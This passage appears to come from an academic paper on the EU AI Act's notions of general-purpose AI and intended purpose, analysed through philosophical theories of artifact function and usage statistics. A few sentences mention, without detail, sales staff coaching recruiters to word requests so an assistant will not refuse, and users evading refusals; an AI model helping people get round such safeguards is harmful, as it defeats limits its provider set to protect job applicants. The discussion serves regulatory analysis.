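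The plural "purposes" does not establish the list reading, because a product can serve a purpose that its maker does not have. A crowbar can serve a burglar's purposes without its manufacturer intending burglary. The Act uses ability to decide whether a system is general-purpose and intention to decide whether it is high-risk, and neither definition connects the two. The July 2026 amendments did not add a connection to the definition of intended purpose, which is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

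The mismatch dates from the drafting of the Act. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission proposed judging risk by sector and intended use, and it kept that approach in its April 2021 proposal for the Act. Boine and Rolnick argue that the proposal's drafters were thinking of narrow statistical software such as COMPAS, which US judges and probation officers used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It was reasonable to assume that software like that had a fixed purpose. But OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months before the proposal.

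The Council, which represents the member states, tried to accommodate such systems in its text of December 2022. It defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. Providers had duties similar to those for high-risk systems, unless they had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. The definition still depended on the provider's intention, but at the level of technical functions, so it covered many systems. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought it might include even linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition, and another 13% were unsure.

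ChatGPT had appeared a few days before the Council settled its text, and its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to define a general-purpose system as one that can be used in applications for which it was not "intentionally and specifically designed", which is closer to the no-purpose reading. It also proposed separate duties for the underlying models. Boine and Rolnick wrote that adding such provisions to a law built around intended purposes was like "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole". The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The final Act has separate duties for models and defines general-purpose systems by capability, but it keeps the 2021 approach to high-risk uses.

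### Counting distinct tasks

The phrase "distinct tasks" in Article 3(63) raises the problem of levels again, because the number of tasks a model can perform depends on how finely someone divides them. Uuk and colleagues, writing before the text was final, compared four ways of deciding whether a system is general-purpose (quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence), all of which run into hard cases.

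Regulators could judge generality by drawing up an official list of tasks and setting a minimum number that a system must be able to perform, for example ten. One possible source is O\*NET, a US database of occupations. It contains about 19,500 task statements but only about 300 broader work activities, so a system's score would depend heavily on which list regulators chose. The longer list treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks. Ranking applicants and shortlisting them could likewise count as one task or two.

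A simple count of tasks also includes those that a system performs badly. A basic autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, though the result would be poor. Counting only tasks that a system performs well excludes the program, provided that regulators can agree on a minimum standard. Such a standard is sensible for measuring generality but would be a perverse test of risk, because an assistant that ranks applicants badly is more dangerous to them than one that ranks them well.

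Adaptability is how easily a system takes on new tasks, such as from a few examples in a prompt. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a customised version of GPT-3, is a hard case because players could use the model's other abilities with the right prompts. By this measure the game was general-purpose, although its stated purpose was narrow.

Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers make models larger or train them for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, may manage tasks that a similar model with one billion cannot. Developers may discover some of these abilities only after training, when someone tries the right input. Boine and Rolnick mention that GPT-4 could play chess, though not well, without OpenAI having trained it to do so. They also mention that researchers used a language model to reproduce COMPAS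 scores, which predict reoffending, a far more sensitive task than chess. Uuk and colleagues consider observed emergence good evidence that a model is general, but the absence of emergence is only weak evidence that it isn't.

They suggest that passing an agreed threshold on any of the four measures should be enough, although regulators would do best to consider them together. On the list reading, a single use from Annex III makes a system high-risk, so setting the risk tier does not require a full count. But to comply, a provider would need to know every high-risk use on the list so that it could test the assistant for each one, and because of emergence it may not know them all when the product goes on sale.

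The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an indicative criterion instead of a precise list of tasks, which the Commission considers infeasible. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

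The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech may meet it by using 10^24 operations and producing text, but its range of tasks is too narrow for it to be general-purpose. A model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Someone therefore still has to decide what counts as a distinct task in unusual cases.

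### ESM3, a general model of proteins

ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, is one of these unusual cases. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the missing parts. Training the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the Commission's threshold. But ESM3 does not generate human language, so it appears not to meet the criterion's other half.

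*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) says that ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict the structure of a known sequence, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, annotate a protein's function and help refine a design step by step. A protein engineer would count these as several distinct tasks, but a regulator comparing ESM3 with a chatbot may count them all as one, modelling proteins. The Act gives some support to each view. One recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on large amounts of data, should count as general, but the examples in the next recital are models that produce text, audio, images or video.

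Qureshi and colleagues want the Act's systemic-risk duties, which apply only to general-purpose models, to cover ESM3 because it might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They conclude that the Commission's guidelines offer no clear way to apply those duties to ESM3. This is probably too pessimistic, because the guidelines make an exception for models that fail the criterion but can perform many distinct tasks. However, the exception covers ESM3 only if its protein tasks are distinct. The Commission might not consider them distinct, since it treats a model built for "weather patterns or physical systems" as too narrow.

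One of their proposed remedies is to count a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks within a specialised field. This rule would fix the level of description in advance, so the answer would no longer depend on whether a biologist or a regulator was counting the tasks. It would not affect the high-risk tier, though. Annex III has no entry for protein design, so a product intended only for designing proteins would remain outside it even if ESM3 legally became a general-purpose model.

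## Purpose as what the designer intends

The AI Act's definitions of general-purpose AI describe what a product can do, so they do not limit what the assistant in Case A is for, but its maker's intentions might. Many philosophers who study artifacts, meaning objects that people make for a purpose, hold that an artifact is whatever its author intended it to be. Koslicki, who summarises these views, uses "author" to include designers, inventors, builders and producers, so an AI provider would usually qualify. The version closest to Article 3(12) is the use-plan theory in *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009), which is based on how designers tell people to use things.

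### The maker's intention

Dipert's *Artifacts, art works, and agency* (1993) was the first book-length treatment of the subject. It distinguishes instruments, tools and artifacts, as Beth Preston explains in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*. A stone that someone picks up and hammers with is an instrument. If they shape the stone to make it hammer better, it becomes a tool. A claw hammer is an artifact in Dipert's sense, because its maker also intends people to recognise it as a tool. Recruitment software with a list of candidates and a "shortlist" button is recognisable as a hiring tool in this way, but an assistant's empty text box is recognisable only as a place to type a request.

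In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact*, Risto Hilpinen argues that an artifact owes its existence and some of its properties to an author who intended to make a certain kind of object. Hilpinen distinguishes an object's intended character, the description its author had in mind, from its actual character, which is always much richer. For example, a company that builds a model to answer questions and write code may end up with one that can also rank job applicants. That ability is part of the model's actual character, but it is part of the intended character only if the company had it in mind.

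Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, adds that the intention must be "largely successful". A potter who ends up with wet clay all over the walls has not made a cup, but one whose cup has a gap in the base may have made a bad cup. The maker also needs a substantive concept of the thing, because without one there is no standard of success. Thomasson imagines someone who claims to be making a "whitzool" but, when asked what that is, can only answer "one of these". This person is probably not making any kind of thing.

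Thomasson's theory is about what makes something a cup, not what cups are for, and it allows for artifacts without functions, such as some works of art. The difference between what something is and what it is for matters little for hiring tools, because "hiring tool" names a function.

### Broken tools, unused tools and side effects

Designers' intentions explain cases that an object's present abilities cannot. Thomasson points out that if abilities determined what an object was, a broken screwdriver would not be a screwdriver, and a metal sledge shaped like a wok would be a wok. Similarly, if a company sells a program for ranking applicants, that is still the program's purpose even if it ranks them almost at random.

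An object can have a function even if nobody ever uses it. A fire extinguisher that hangs on a wall until it expires is still for putting out fires. Preston's entry describes a harder case, the novel prototype that does not work. It has no history of use and cannot do what it was designed to do, so the designer's intention seems to be the only possible source of its function. Theories of selected function, which explain what objects are for by why people keep making them, do not easily account for this case. The case matters for AI regulation because a provider has to classify its product before anyone has bought it.

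Intentions also separate functions from side effects. Houkes and Vermaas observe that a car transports people, pollutes the air and makes noise, but only transporting people is its function. Likewise, an AI assistant answers questions, consumes electricity and sometimes invents references. But not every intention behind a product gives it a function. A company may make a phone to increase its market share, but nobody would classify the phone as a "market-share-enlarger". An intention-based theory needs a way to pick out the relevant intentions, and Houkes and Vermaas do this with use plans.

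### The use-plan theory

A use plan is a series of actions, involving an object, that a user can follow to reach a goal. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, gives the example of driving a car. The driver may fasten the seat belt before or after checking the fuel, but must engage the clutch before shifting gear. The goal gives the plan this structure. Releasing the hand brake is essential for driving but unnecessary for someone who only wants to listen to the radio in the garage.

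On this theory, designing primarily means making a use plan and communicating it to others. A designer doesn't have to create a new object, because a plan can rely entirely on things that already exist. The theory therefore suits the AI industry well. A company that builds a recruitment product on someone else's model is the designer of that product because it wrote the plan that recruiters follow.

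The focus on plans also avoids the odd result that language models are only next-word predictors. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) suggests that if design permanently settled a thing's function, perhaps we should treat them that way. Developers train models to predict the next word, but providers do not sell assistants with a plan whose goal is a predicted word.

Houkes and Vermaas define functions in terms of these plans. Someone can justifiably ascribe an ability to an object as its function, relative to a particular use plan, if and only if:

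- they believe that the object has the ability;
- they believe that the plan reaches its goal partly because of this ability;
- they can justify both beliefs from some account, meaning a body of evidence or knowledge; and
- they have either communicated the plan to other people and vouched for these beliefs, or received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

According to Preston's entry, ICE theory is named for intention, causal role and evolution. "Evolution" refers to how designers pass plans on to users, who pass them on to other users.

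For a coffee maker, the plan is to pour in water, fill a filter with ground coffee and switch the machine on, and the goal is a fresh cup of coffee. The designer believes that the machine can heat water and pass it through the coffee, and that the plan works partly because of this. Tests and basic physics justify both beliefs. The designer selects the machine for this role and explains the plan in a leaflet. A buyer who reads the leaflet can then ascribe the same function to the machine on the designer's word. The machine also hums and warms the kitchen, but these are not functions, because the plan does not depend on them.

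The theory can also explain malfunction. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish effective use, which reaches its goal, from proper use, which follows a socially established plan, typically one from recognised designers. If a coffee maker's heating element burns out, the owner can follow the proper plan exactly and still get no coffee, so the use is proper but not effective.

An object can have more than one function if it has more than one plan. People take an occasional high dose of aspirin to relieve pain, or a lower daily dose to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas count these as two plans because they have different goals, so the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. This suggests a way to limit the list of purposes in Case A. Leaving aside plans that users devise, the assistant would have a function for each plan its provider has communicated, and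 no others.

### Two assistants under the theory

Houkes and Vermaas wrote the conditions for physical and chemical abilities, but the conditions apply to software with little change. In Case C, the provider publishes instructions for tasks such as drafting letters and summarising reports. These tasks meet all four conditions if the provider has good evidence that the assistant can do them. Ranking applicants does not meet all four. The provider may believe that the underlying model can rank them, and may even have test results to prove it, but it has told employers not to use the assistant for this and has not communicated a plan for reaching a shortlist with it.

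The assistant's refusals support this conclusion. Houkes notes that designers also guide people through a product's physical features, such as speed bumps or the heavy keys that stop hotel guests from taking them away. An assistant that refuses to rank applicants similarly steers employers away from using it for hiring. Hiring would remain outside its functions even if a few requests got past the refusals, because the provider would still not have offered a plan for using it that way.

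Case A is less clear. The provider tells customers that the assistant is for everything, so it presumably believes that the assistant can rank applicants, though it may have no evidence of this. It has also told employers that they may pursue any goal with the assistant, but it hasn't told them how to get from forty applications to a sound shortlist. Whether hiring is a function of this assistant depends on whether this open invitation counts as a use plan.

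### The parallel with Article 3(12)

Houkes lists handbooks, vendors, trainers and commercials as ways for designers to communicate their plans. Most of these have counterparts among the materials listed in Article 3(12). On both approaches, an intention has no effect until the maker communicates it.

Both also let intentions change. Houkes describes how Spencer Silver tried to develop a strong glue and produced a very weak one, which failed under his plan but was ideal for another designer's later plan to make removable notes. Under the AI Act, a provider that switches from advertising its assistant for essays to advertising it for shortlisting has changed the assistant's intended purpose, regardless of what the provider intended when it trained the model.

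The main difference between the use-plan theory and the AI Act is that the theory explains function while the Act allocates duties, which is why the Act has no equivalent of the justification condition. Suppose a company advertises an assistant that identifies good employees from their handwriting, with no evidence that it works. On the use-plan theory, the company cannot justifiably claim that identifying good employees is the assistant's function. Under Article 3(12), identifying good employees is still the intended purpose. It should be, because a justification condition would give applicants the least protection from the least reliable products.

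Houkes does draw some conclusions about responsibility from the example of a driver who replaces her car with one that is identical except for a catalytic converter. She keeps using leaded fuel, which clogs the converter, and then complains about the car's performance. She used the car incorrectly, but she is not to blame if she could not have known that the plan had changed. This reasoning settles a dispute between a maker and a user, but a rejected job applicant is neither and may never have seen the product or its instructions.

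The basic theory also includes only effectiveness and efficiency as standards for judging plans, not safety. Houkes mentions lawsuits over "light" cigarettes, in which the manufacturers' duty to warn people competes with smokers' responsibility for their own health. He writes that the theory may help to analyse these disputes but offers no easy way to decide them.

Vaccari (2011) criticises the research programme to which Houkes and Vermaas belong for concentrating on ascriptions and justified beliefs without giving a persuasive account of what artifacts are. This is a smaller problem for regulation than for metaphysics, because a market surveillance authority needs to know what purpose it can justifiably ascribe to an assistant, not the assistant's ultimate nature.

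### Mistaken and insincere designers

Designers can be wrong about what their products do. The use-plan theory allows false beliefs as long as they are justified, so a designer can ascribe a function based on good tests that later prove misleading. Some other intention-based theories are more permissive. Preston's entry quotes Karen Neander's view that it is enough if the designer "believes or hopes" that an object will have the desired effect. On this view, it is easy to say that a fertility charm is for fertility, while Houkes and Vermaas would first have to ask what evidence its makers had.

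Designers may also not know everything their product can do, as with the emergent abilities of AI models. A provider cannot communicate a plan for using an ability it does not know about, so that ability is not a function the provider intended. This is a reasonable account of purpose, but it makes purpose an incomplete guide to risk.

Insincerity seems a greater threat. *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, by the philosopher Don Ihde, recalls the question from literary theory of how readers can tell whether even a living author is telling the truth about what a text means. Similarly, a provider could publicly exclude hiring as a use while hoping that recruiters will ignore the exclusion.

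The communication condition deals with most of this problem. As *Knowledge of artefact functions* argues, people know what products are for mainly through testimony and a social division of labour. Under the ICE theory, users therefore need the plan and testimony about the designer's beliefs, not access to the designer's mind. If a provider advertises its assistant for hiring but privately thinks it useless for that, employers who have no reason to doubt the advert can still justifiably treat hiring as its function. A provider's private hope of attracting recruiters is not a use plan, just as its hope of gaining market share is not.

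A provider could still communicate one thing in public and another in private. If its sales staff show a recruitment agency how to word requests so that the assistant will not refuse them, they have communicated a use plan for hiring, despite the published exclusion. Their explanation would also be a sales statement under Article 3(12). An authority may have trouble finding out about the conversation, but once it does, the provider's insincerity does not prevent it from applying either the theory or the law.

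### Companies without a single intention

Thomasson's potter works alone, whereas large teams build AI assistants. The researchers may want the most capable model possible, the safety staff may want it to refuse hiring requests, and the sales staff may want recruiters as customers. Houkes admits that the use-plan analysis "has nothing to say about teamwork". *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds* (Pearce 2016) quotes a passage in which Houkes and Vermaas also use teamwork as an objection to Thomasson. Engineers' intentions often still conflict even when they work closely together, so they may share no intention that determines what kind of thing they have made.

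Pearce replies that people can intend something as a group without agreeing about the product. Pearce uses Raimo Tuomela's theory of cooperation to argue that they need a shared commitment to a joint plan, agreed roles, and a belief that the others are cooperating too. One example is *waigaya*, a type of meeting at Honda in which all participants have equal standing and must dispute every idea. The meeting still ends with a list of who will do what and by when. Employees who argued against the decision can still work together to carry it out.

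This explains how a divided company can intend to build an assistant. But the company may still have no intention about hiring, because a team can release a product without settling that question. The company's published materials are a more useful guide. If it has published instructions for shortlisting applicants, it has committed itself to that use, even if half its engineers disagree. The AI Act takes the same approach by attributing the intention to the provider as a whole. This approach fails if different departments publish conflicting messages, as may have happened in Case B, because the materials would then contain the same disagreement as the company.

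### Whether makers own the meaning of their products

More broadly, Ihde criticizes the "designer fallacy", the belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. *Mimetic Poet* (2024) applies this criticism to generative AI and suggests asking what a design might make possible instead of what its function is. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) goes further, arguing that use can be the ultimate test of function. On this view, an AI-generated text could be law without any author's intention behind it if people used it as law.

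People use products in ways their designers never imagined. Houkes accepts this and treats users who devise and pass on a new plan as designers themselves. Hilpinen likewise says that people can evaluate an object for any purpose they might use it for, not just its author's. An employer can therefore call an AI assistant a poor judge of applicants without implying that its provider made it to judge applicants.

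Preston's subtler objection is that makers' intentions are themselves products of their culture. People can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that has plates and potted plants. Similarly, an AI provider may get the idea of screening CVs from watching its customers. But the intention is still the provider's. Houkes considers the source of a plan less important than its justification and communication. If a provider copies a plan from its users and puts it in an advert, it has vouched for that plan to everyone who sees the advert.

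Asking what a technology makes possible does little to identify the purpose of a general-purpose assistant, though the question is useful for an artist or an inventor. The assistant in Case A makes so many things possible that it would again have an almost unlimited list of purposes.

### Whether an open invitation is a use plan

The most important objection for general-purpose AI is that "use it for whatever you like" may have too little content to be a use plan, because it leaves out the goal that gives a plan its structure. Without a goal, no step is necessary or out of order, and nobody can use the assistant incorrectly. Thomasson's whitzool maker has the same difficulty, because "it does everything" is not much better than "one of these" as a standard of success.

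Issuing the invitation is also a different act from communicating a plan. *Designed things technical functions and speech act theory* explains functions using J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, what they do in saying it, and the effects of saying it. On this view, a provider that says "use it to shortlist applicants" is recommending a use, while one that says "use it for whatever you like" is mainly giving permission. Permission alone does not make a use the provider's purpose, just as a landlord who lets a tenant use the spare room for anything has not provided a nursery if the tenant puts a cot in it.

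One could reply that the invitation does come with a very general plan: describe a task, supply any material it requires, read the answer and ask for corrections. Customers can follow this plan badly, for example by forgetting to attach the applications. The plan's goal is to get help with a task, and the provider can justify its belief that the plan works by testing the assistant on a broad sample of tasks. So the assistant in Case A has a function, which is to help with tasks that people describe in words.

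This function is close to the abstract purpose of producing text on request, and it does not include ranking applicants. General evidence about an assistant does not justify a specific claim about how it ranks applicants, because the assistant could write code and summarise reports very well but still mark down applicants who have taken parental leave.

Houkes and Vermaas discuss a similar problem with mobile phones and organisers. They write that such devices, as they gain functions, "play a role in many determinate use plans, or none clearly". They regard this as a curious consequence of defining artifacts by their use plans, not as a refutation of that definition. A phone from 2009 had many determinate use plans, because its designers had built the alarm clock, calculator and camera separately and could explain each one. An AI assistant whose provider says only that it is for everything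 is closer to having no determinate use plan.

Most real providers go beyond such an invitation and also publish sample prompts, templates and customer stories, many of which are use plans for particular tasks. If one of these shows a recruiter sorting applications, and the provider has evidence that this works, hiring is a function of the assistant. In Case A, however, the provider neither specifically mentions hiring nor excludes it, so the elements of a hiring function come from both the provider and the employer. The provider vouches for the ability by claiming that the assistant can do anything, and the employer supplies the goal and the steps.

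The objection limits the theory for general-purpose AI but does not defeat it. The theory still identifies an assistant's purpose wherever the provider has communicated definite plans, and it explains why hiring is not a purpose in Case C. It also implies that the provider has not designed a general assistant for its many other uses. This is plausible as a claim about design but would be a bad basis for legal duties. A provider would give its assistant a hiring function by testing it on job applications and publishing careful instructions for recruiters. It could avoid this by skipping the tests and advertising the assistant "for everything", so the easiest way to avoid regulation would be to stay vague.

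The Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating a provider that states its system's purpose vaguely as intending the high-risk uses it has not consistently excluded. The use-plan theory does not support this as a description of what the provider designed. A better justification is that the provider can name, test and exclude uses, and should bear the consequences if it does not. Ferrario recommends that providers report intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test, including for generative systems. If the law required this, an authority could reject "any task" as a statement of purpose and ask which tasks the provider is prepared to vouch for.

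## Purpose as what people use the product for

Customers may use an assistant in specific ways even when its provider is vague about what it is for. Recruiters might use it to rank applicants every week, recommend it to colleagues and renew their subscriptions because of this use. Several philosophers hold that facts like these can give a product a function its designer never communicated, or even one the designer opposed. Some base this function on the product's history, and others on what a community accepts the product as being for.

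Actual use is not among the materials listed in Article 3(12), so these theories can't settle the legal question directly. They do help to separate customer uses that have shaped the product from those that have not.

### Functions that come from history

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) set out the theory of proper functions, mainly with living things in mind. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. That is partly why hearts exist today, and the noise played no part in it. An effect is a thing's proper function if the thing is a copy of earlier things that had the effect, and exists partly because they had it. For products, a selected function is an effect that explains why people keep making or keeping objects of that kind.

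How often an effect occurs does not determine whether it is a function. In Millikan's best-known example, almost no sperm ever fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded explain why sperm continue to be produced. Similarly, ranking applicants could be a rare use of an assistant and still be one of its functions, if that use kept the product on the market.

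A new product has no earlier copies to get a function from, so Millikan adds derived functions, which come from whatever produced the thing. A prototype hiring tool is for hiring because the function of its maker's intention was to produce a tool for hiring. A product can therefore have one function from its maker's intention and a different one from its history.

In *Functional Beauty* (2008), Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson adapted the historical approach to function to fit markets. On their account, a product has a function if products of its kind exist now because earlier ones performed that function in the recent past and so met a need or want in the marketplace. This success must have led people to make and distribute more of them, or to preserve the old ones. Because only the recent past counts, a product can lose a function. For example, a castle that a town maintains for tourists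 no longer has the function of defence.

On this account, a product can have a function that its manufacturer warns against. Manufacturers of cotton buds warn customers not to put them in their ears, but many customers buy them to clean their ears. If cleaning ears keeps cotton buds on the market, it is one of their functions despite the warning.

Beth Preston's *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) argues that a single account of function is not enough. Preston accepts proper functions, which come from a history of selection, but adds system functions, which depend on the role a thing currently plays in a larger system. A chair that holds a door open has the system function of a doorstop, although its proper function is seating. Preston also gives designers less authority than Millikan does, and denies that a designer's intention alone gives a new prototype a proper function.

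This pluralism is useful for regulation because different people create the two kinds of function. When a firm owner uses an AI assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant immediately has a system function in the firm's hiring. Ranking applicants becomes a proper function of the assistant only if such uses affect what the provider continues to make.

### Functions that a community assigns

John Searle argues in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that functions always depend on people who assign them. A screwdriver performs its function through its physical shape, but a banknote performs its function only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls the banknote's function a status function. He also describes a wall around a village that decays into a line of stones. The stones could not stop anyone, but they still work as a boundary if people recognise them as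 one. Searle's general formula for such cases is "X counts as Y in context C".

In hiring, an assistant can produce a list of five names, but the list has the status of a shortlist only in a firm whose managers treat it as one. If an employee generates the same list at home out of curiosity and deletes it, the list has no effect on who gets an interview.

Marcel Scheele's *Function and use of technical artefacts* (2006) emphasises the norms and institutions that surround users. On this approach, a product's proper function depends partly on which uses a community supports and which it discourages. Suppose employers' associations ran courses on shortlisting job applicants with general-purpose assistants, personnel departments wrote the method into their procedures, and applicants came to expect it. Shortlisting would then arguably be one of the things assistants are for. A single employer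 shortlisting this way in secret would not have the same effect, because no shared practice would have changed.

A social function is weak evidence of what the provider intended, because the practice could spread without the provider's encouragement or even knowledge. It can also be hard to say whose acceptance matters. Recruiters might regard the assistant as a normal way to screen people while most applicants object, and the high-risk rules protect the applicants.

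### When a new use becomes a function

The historical theories suggest three conditions for a new use to become a function of a product:

- People repeatedly use the product in this way, and it works well enough for them to continue.
- Their use helps to explain why the maker keeps making the product, or why it makes later versions as it does.
- This explanation still holds, so the use has not merely been important at some time in the past.

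If one employer uses the product once to rank applicants, that use fails the first condition. If thousands of employers do so every week, the use meets the first condition but not necessarily the second, because the provider might have made exactly the same product without them. Social theories replace the second condition with acceptance by a community.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber illustrate the second condition with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started to play with it, and the manufacturer began selling the same substance as a toy, then improved it for play by adding colours and making moulds. They argue that Play-Doh became a toy through changes in both its use and its development.

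WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it to lubricate things and remove rust. In the three philosophers' view, a use changes what a product is for when the maker alters later versions to serve that use. The company has released variations of WD-40, including one for bicycles, but they think the basic product has stayed largely the same. They conclude that it is still "just a water displacer", however well it lubricates.

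The answer for WD-40 could be different under Parsons and Carlson's account. If most buyers want it as a lubricant, their demand may explain why shops still stock it. Lubrication would then be a function of WD-40, even with the original formula. The company may have left the formula alone because it already lubricated well enough. The fact that a product hasn't changed is therefore poor evidence against a new use having become a function.

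The Play-Doh test is useful for allocating a provider's duties because it depends on something the provider did. Under the market test, a company could acquire duties merely because recruiters liked a product it had made for other people. But an assistant might rank applicants well from its first release, and its provider might earn a great deal from recruiters without ever needing to improve it for them. So deliberate changes for a use should count as strong evidence of a function but should not be required in every case.

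### Models that learn from user feedback

Providers of assistants change their products much more often than the makers of WD-40 do, and partly in response to users, so Play-Doh is a natural comparison. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* applies this comparison to language models in two steps. First, training a model to predict the next word makes it a word predictor rather than just a number cruncher. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training. This second stage optimises the model for answering questions, giving advice or, in some cases, writing medical reports, so predicting words is no longer all it is for.

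By the same reasoning, a provider that trained its assistant on thousands of job applications ranked by experts would have made a hiring tool. The ranked applications would play the same role as Play-Doh's colours and moulds.

The word "selected" is close to literal here. In a simple reinforcement learning model, a successful response gains weight, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that this process looks like natural selection if one reads the weights as shares of a population, with successful types becoming more common.

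As with natural selection, nobody has to intend the result. Suppose recruiters praise an assistant's shortlists, and the provider automatically uses all such praise in training. The assistant could get better at shortlisting even if nobody at the company had thought about recruitment. Shortlisting can then count as a function under a theory based on history, but it is an intended purpose under Article 3(12) only if the use also appears in the provider's materials.

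However, an assistant can get better at ranking applicants without being selected for that ability. Elliott Sober explains the difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy that lets only small balls fall through its holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because the colour made no difference. Similarly, a provider may reward an assistant for following instructions and reading long documents carefully. Both skills help with ranking applicants, so that ability improves as a by-product. This plausibly explains much of the improvement in general assistants, so better rankings alone prove little about what the provider was aiming at.

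It also matters who gives the feedback. A recruiter who likes a shortlist can rate it highly, but the applicants the assistant left off usually never see it. Training on such ratings selects for shortlists that please recruiters, which may include shortlists that match their prejudices. If hiring did become a function of an assistant in this way, nobody would have optimised that function for fairness.

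A provider can also train its product against a use. The provider in Case C has made its assistant refuse to rank applicants. If it uses recruiters' successful attempts to get around the refusals to make them more reliable, each version will be less useful to recruiters than the last. The recruiters will then have influenced the product by making it less suited to their use, whereas the children who played with wallpaper cleaner led to a product better suited to theirs.

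### Evidence that a provider optimises for hiring

An authority applying the Play-Doh test would need evidence about how the provider develops its assistant, and some of that evidence would be more informative than the rest.

| Evidence | Why it suggests optimisation for hiring | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The provider pays recruiters to write or grade shortlists for training | The training directly rewards good shortlists | The examples teach the assistant to refuse |
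| It chooses between versions by their scores on a hiring test | Hiring performance affects what it releases | The test is one of hundreds with equal weight |
| It adds a link to software for tracking job applicants | The feature has little use outside recruitment | Another company built the link |
| New versions improve more at ranking applicants than at ranking holiday homes | The improvement is specific to hiring | Chance, or more CVs in general training data |
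| It tests shortlists for bias | It expects people to use them | It is deciding whether to block the use |

The test for bias should be treated as only weak evidence that a provider has adopted hiring as a purpose. If authorities treated it as proof, providers would have a reason not to look for bias. The provider's use of the results is better evidence. Using them to produce better shortlists optimises the product for hiring, while using them to strengthen refusals makes it less usable for hiring.

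Records of why the provider made a change are usually better evidence than the change itself, because they help show whether the provider would have made it if nobody had used the assistant for hiring. If the provider's technical documentation gives hiring as the reason, the evidence also falls within Article 3(12), and an authority hardly needs a theory of function.

Providers can measure how well they serve particular uses and find out where users are least satisfied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used a classifier to judge from people's next messages whether they were satisfied with an answer. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, but only by 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for images and other media.

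The study measures these ratios but does not show that OpenAI trained its models to improve any of them. If a provider tracked recruiters' satisfaction in the same way and repeatedly chose the version that raised it, the case that its product has a hiring function would be strong.

### Three measures of typical use

It is often easier to find out what people do with a product than why its maker changed it. A typical use is one that accounts for a substantial part of a product's actual use, in a stated population and over a stated period. This is a statistical fact, whereas a selected function is part of an explanation of why the product exists or has the features it has. The definition also leaves open how to measure "a substantial part". There are at least three ways:

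- Share of use is the number of messages or conversations for a purpose, divided by the total.
- Number of people is how many different people use the product for that purpose at least once in the period.
- Share of revenue is the income that the provider earns from that purpose, divided by its total income from the product.

A hypothetical assistant has 10 million users, who together send a billion messages and pay EUR 50 million in one month. The table shows four of its uses. The same person can be counted in several rows.

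| Use | People | Messages | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 400,000 (4%) | 400 million (40%) | EUR 5 million (10%) |
| Recipes | 6 million (60%) | 30 million (3%) | EUR 2.5 million (5%) |
| Programming | 500,000 (5%) | 300 million (30%) | EUR 25 million (50%) |
| Ranking applicants | 50,000 (0.5%) | 1 million (0.1%) | EUR 4 million (8%) |

The most typical use depends on the measure. Role play accounts for the most messages, recipes attract the most users, and programming earns the most revenue. Ranking applicants accounts for a negligible share of messages and users but earns more than recipes do. A provider could therefore find a statistic to support calling its product a companion, a cooking assistant or a programming tool.

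Revenue comes closest to Parsons and Carlson's account, because income helps explain why a company keeps selling a product. Revenue is also the hardest to divide between uses. A small firm may pay for one subscription and use it for invoices, emails and job applications. One could assign the whole fee to the use whose failure would make the firm cancel, but the firm might not know which use that is, and the provider almost certainly wouldn't.

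### What the usage studies found

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and classified one message from each. They excluded users who said they were under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of sharing their messages for training, as well as conversations that users had deleted. Software removed personal information, and then a language model assigned each message to a category, usually with the ten previous messages as context. No human read the sampled messages. To check the method, the researchers compared the model's classifications of public conversations with human judgements.

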